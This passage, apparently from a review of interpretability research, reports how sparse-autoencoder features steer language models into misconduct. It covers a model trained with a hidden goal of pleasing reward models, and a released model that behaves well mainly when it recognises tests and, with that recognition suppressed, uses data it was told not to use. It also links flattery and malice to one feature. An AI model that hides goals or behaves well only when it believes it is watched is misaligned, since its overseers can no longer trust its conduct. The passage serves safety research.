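In both Gemma models, steering with a single feature caused more misconduct than fine-tuning had. Because strong steering can damage any model, the researchers also steered three of the models with 50 features chosen at random from the same lists of most-changed features. At their best settings, the random features caused misconduct in an average of 0.06–0.20% of answers, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the hand-picked features, including those that failed. The content of the features therefore matters, although most features with suspicious labels had no effect.

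Features with mild labels could restore good conduct here too. In the models trained on bad medical advice, turning up a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut Gemma 2's misconduct rate from 27.5% to 1.25%. Turning up a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut Llama's rate from 23% to under 2%.

To see where the harmful features might come from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and collected the ones that activated each feature most strongly. They found descriptions of villains on fan sites, first-person accounts of abuse, and mocking opinion pieces on many subjects. They couldn't check whether these documents were in the models' training data, which is not public.

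The researchers then fine-tuned models on documents like these, rewritten only to remove web clutter and paired with a suitable question. Misconduct stayed below 5%, and many of the answers became incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration led to about 10% misconduct, and the models' answers stayed mostly coherent. New questions and answers based on random documents caused less misconduct (4% against 10% in one comparison on Gemma 3). One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already knows to the role of assistant, rather than teaching it a new one.

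### A document feature that became part of the assistant

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal. They first gave it invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models. The documents listed biases that such models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model began to act on other biases in the list too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

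The Anthropic team that traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku studied this model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. They trained it only on pretraining text, which included the invented documents but no chats. One feature represented the biases. In pretraining text, it fired almost only on passages about the study or the biases it described.

The team then gave the model 100 short questions and statements on any subject in chat format, and the feature fired on all 100. Without the chat format, it fired on only one of the same texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the listed biases concerns poems. Five related features fired on 100%, 19%, 68%, 92% and 100% of the chat versions, and on 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% and 3% of the plain ones. Training had turned a topic feature into part of how the model represents its own role, a change that the feature's examples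 from pretraining text do not reveal.

To see whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers inhibited them in three cases:

- **Poems.** The model tended to add a second poem about the poem it had just written, a bias it had never been trained to act on. Inhibiting the features cut the probability of this from about 48% to about 12%.
- **Law schools.** After listing some good law schools, the model urged the user to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 continuations and to vote in 56%. With the features inhibited, these fell to 6% and 0%.
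- **Soup.** When a user asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the push towards that word came from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, although inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

The training directly rewarded the chocolate answers. It apparently made the cooking features themselves promote chocolate, as well as strengthening the general aim, so inhibiting every feature labelled as reward-model bias would not remove all of the biased behaviour.

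### Suspicion in a released model

These models were all made to misbehave, but Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, covers training meant to improve a commercial model. Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer partway through post-training, the stage after pretraining. It used the SAE to compare an early snapshot with the finished model on tests that tempt a model to misbehave, such as by letting it delete evidence against itself.

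The features that rose most on these tests included ones labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The first fires on false statements and invented terms, and it rose more than any other feature on two of the tests. Two features that fell concern harmful AI characters with a mystical tone and jailbreaks about misaligned AIs. No features for deception or secrecy were among those that changed.

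The model had also become more likely to remark that it was being tested, so Anthropic wanted to know how much of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the tests. The researchers inhibited ten SAE features, one at a time, including the four that had risen and one for living in a simulation or a dream. They also inhibited four directions computed without an SAE, by subtracting the activations for one statement from those for another, such as "real scenario" from "fictional scenario".

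On 100 test scenarios, the unmodified model wrote that it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made it do so less often. Misbehaviour rose as high as 8–9% for some directions but was 0–5% for most. Inhibiting ten random features of the same size caused no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios.

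The effect depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, inhibition caused one or a few cases of misbehaviour, and in a set about financial crime it caused none. A longer simulated task included user data labelled "do not use". The unmodified model left the data alone, but with the suspicion feature inhibited, the model used it and wrote that it was breaking the rule.

A feature for suspicious content helps the model spot fraud or fake news and has no obvious connection with ethics. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more prominent. The researchers can't rule out that some directions also carry information about good behaviour, or that inhibiting these directions partly degraded the model's reasoning.

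They also checked how well the four features predicted the model's behaviour without any intervention, using 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance, so they explain only a small part of why the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly.

### Few controls, general concepts

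These results could mean that safety is separable, because a few features are enough to control conduct. The random-feature comparisons support this reading, as does the assistant persona feature in GPT-4o, which restored good conduct without making the answers incoherent. However, controlling conduct through these features doesn't show that they caused the misconduct. Zeroing ten features in the open models left some misconduct, and in Qwen and Gemma 2 the features that best induced misconduct couldn't reliably remove it. In GPT-4o, no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misconduct.

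The other reading is that safety is not separable, because the features that control it stand for general things, such as villains, sarcasm, explanation and suspicion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They ranked features without comparing two models. Instead, they sampled good and bad answers to the same prompts from one model and estimated how much each feature had contributed to an answer:

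$$-(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\left((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the answer's prediction loss and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over many prompts. A feature scores highly if strengthening it would make the answer more likely and it is already stronger than usual. The researchers subtracted the scores for good answers from the scores for bad ones.

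Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked features for a model trained on wrong health information and for one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature came first for both. It fires on long, heated political arguments, and steering with it makes answers aggressive and inflammatory. In separate, well-behaved models, turning it up increased broad misconduct by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. They call this convergence surprising. The feature increases both flattery and malice, which people would normally think of as separate failings.

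The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Pushing along a few directions appears to be enough to change a model's conduct, and the text that activates those directions suggests that the model also uses them for much else.

The effect of suppressing the toxic persona feature on its other uses, such as satire, is largely unmeasured. The steering experiments mainly tested for misconduct and incoherence, and a model that could no longer write satire would pass both tests. A direct test would be to suppress the feature in a misaligned model, then ask it for a villain's speech, a sarcastic restaurant review and ordinary advice. If the advice improved and the villain was still convincing, a developer could control the assistant's conduct separately from the characters it writes, even though the feature represents villains in general.
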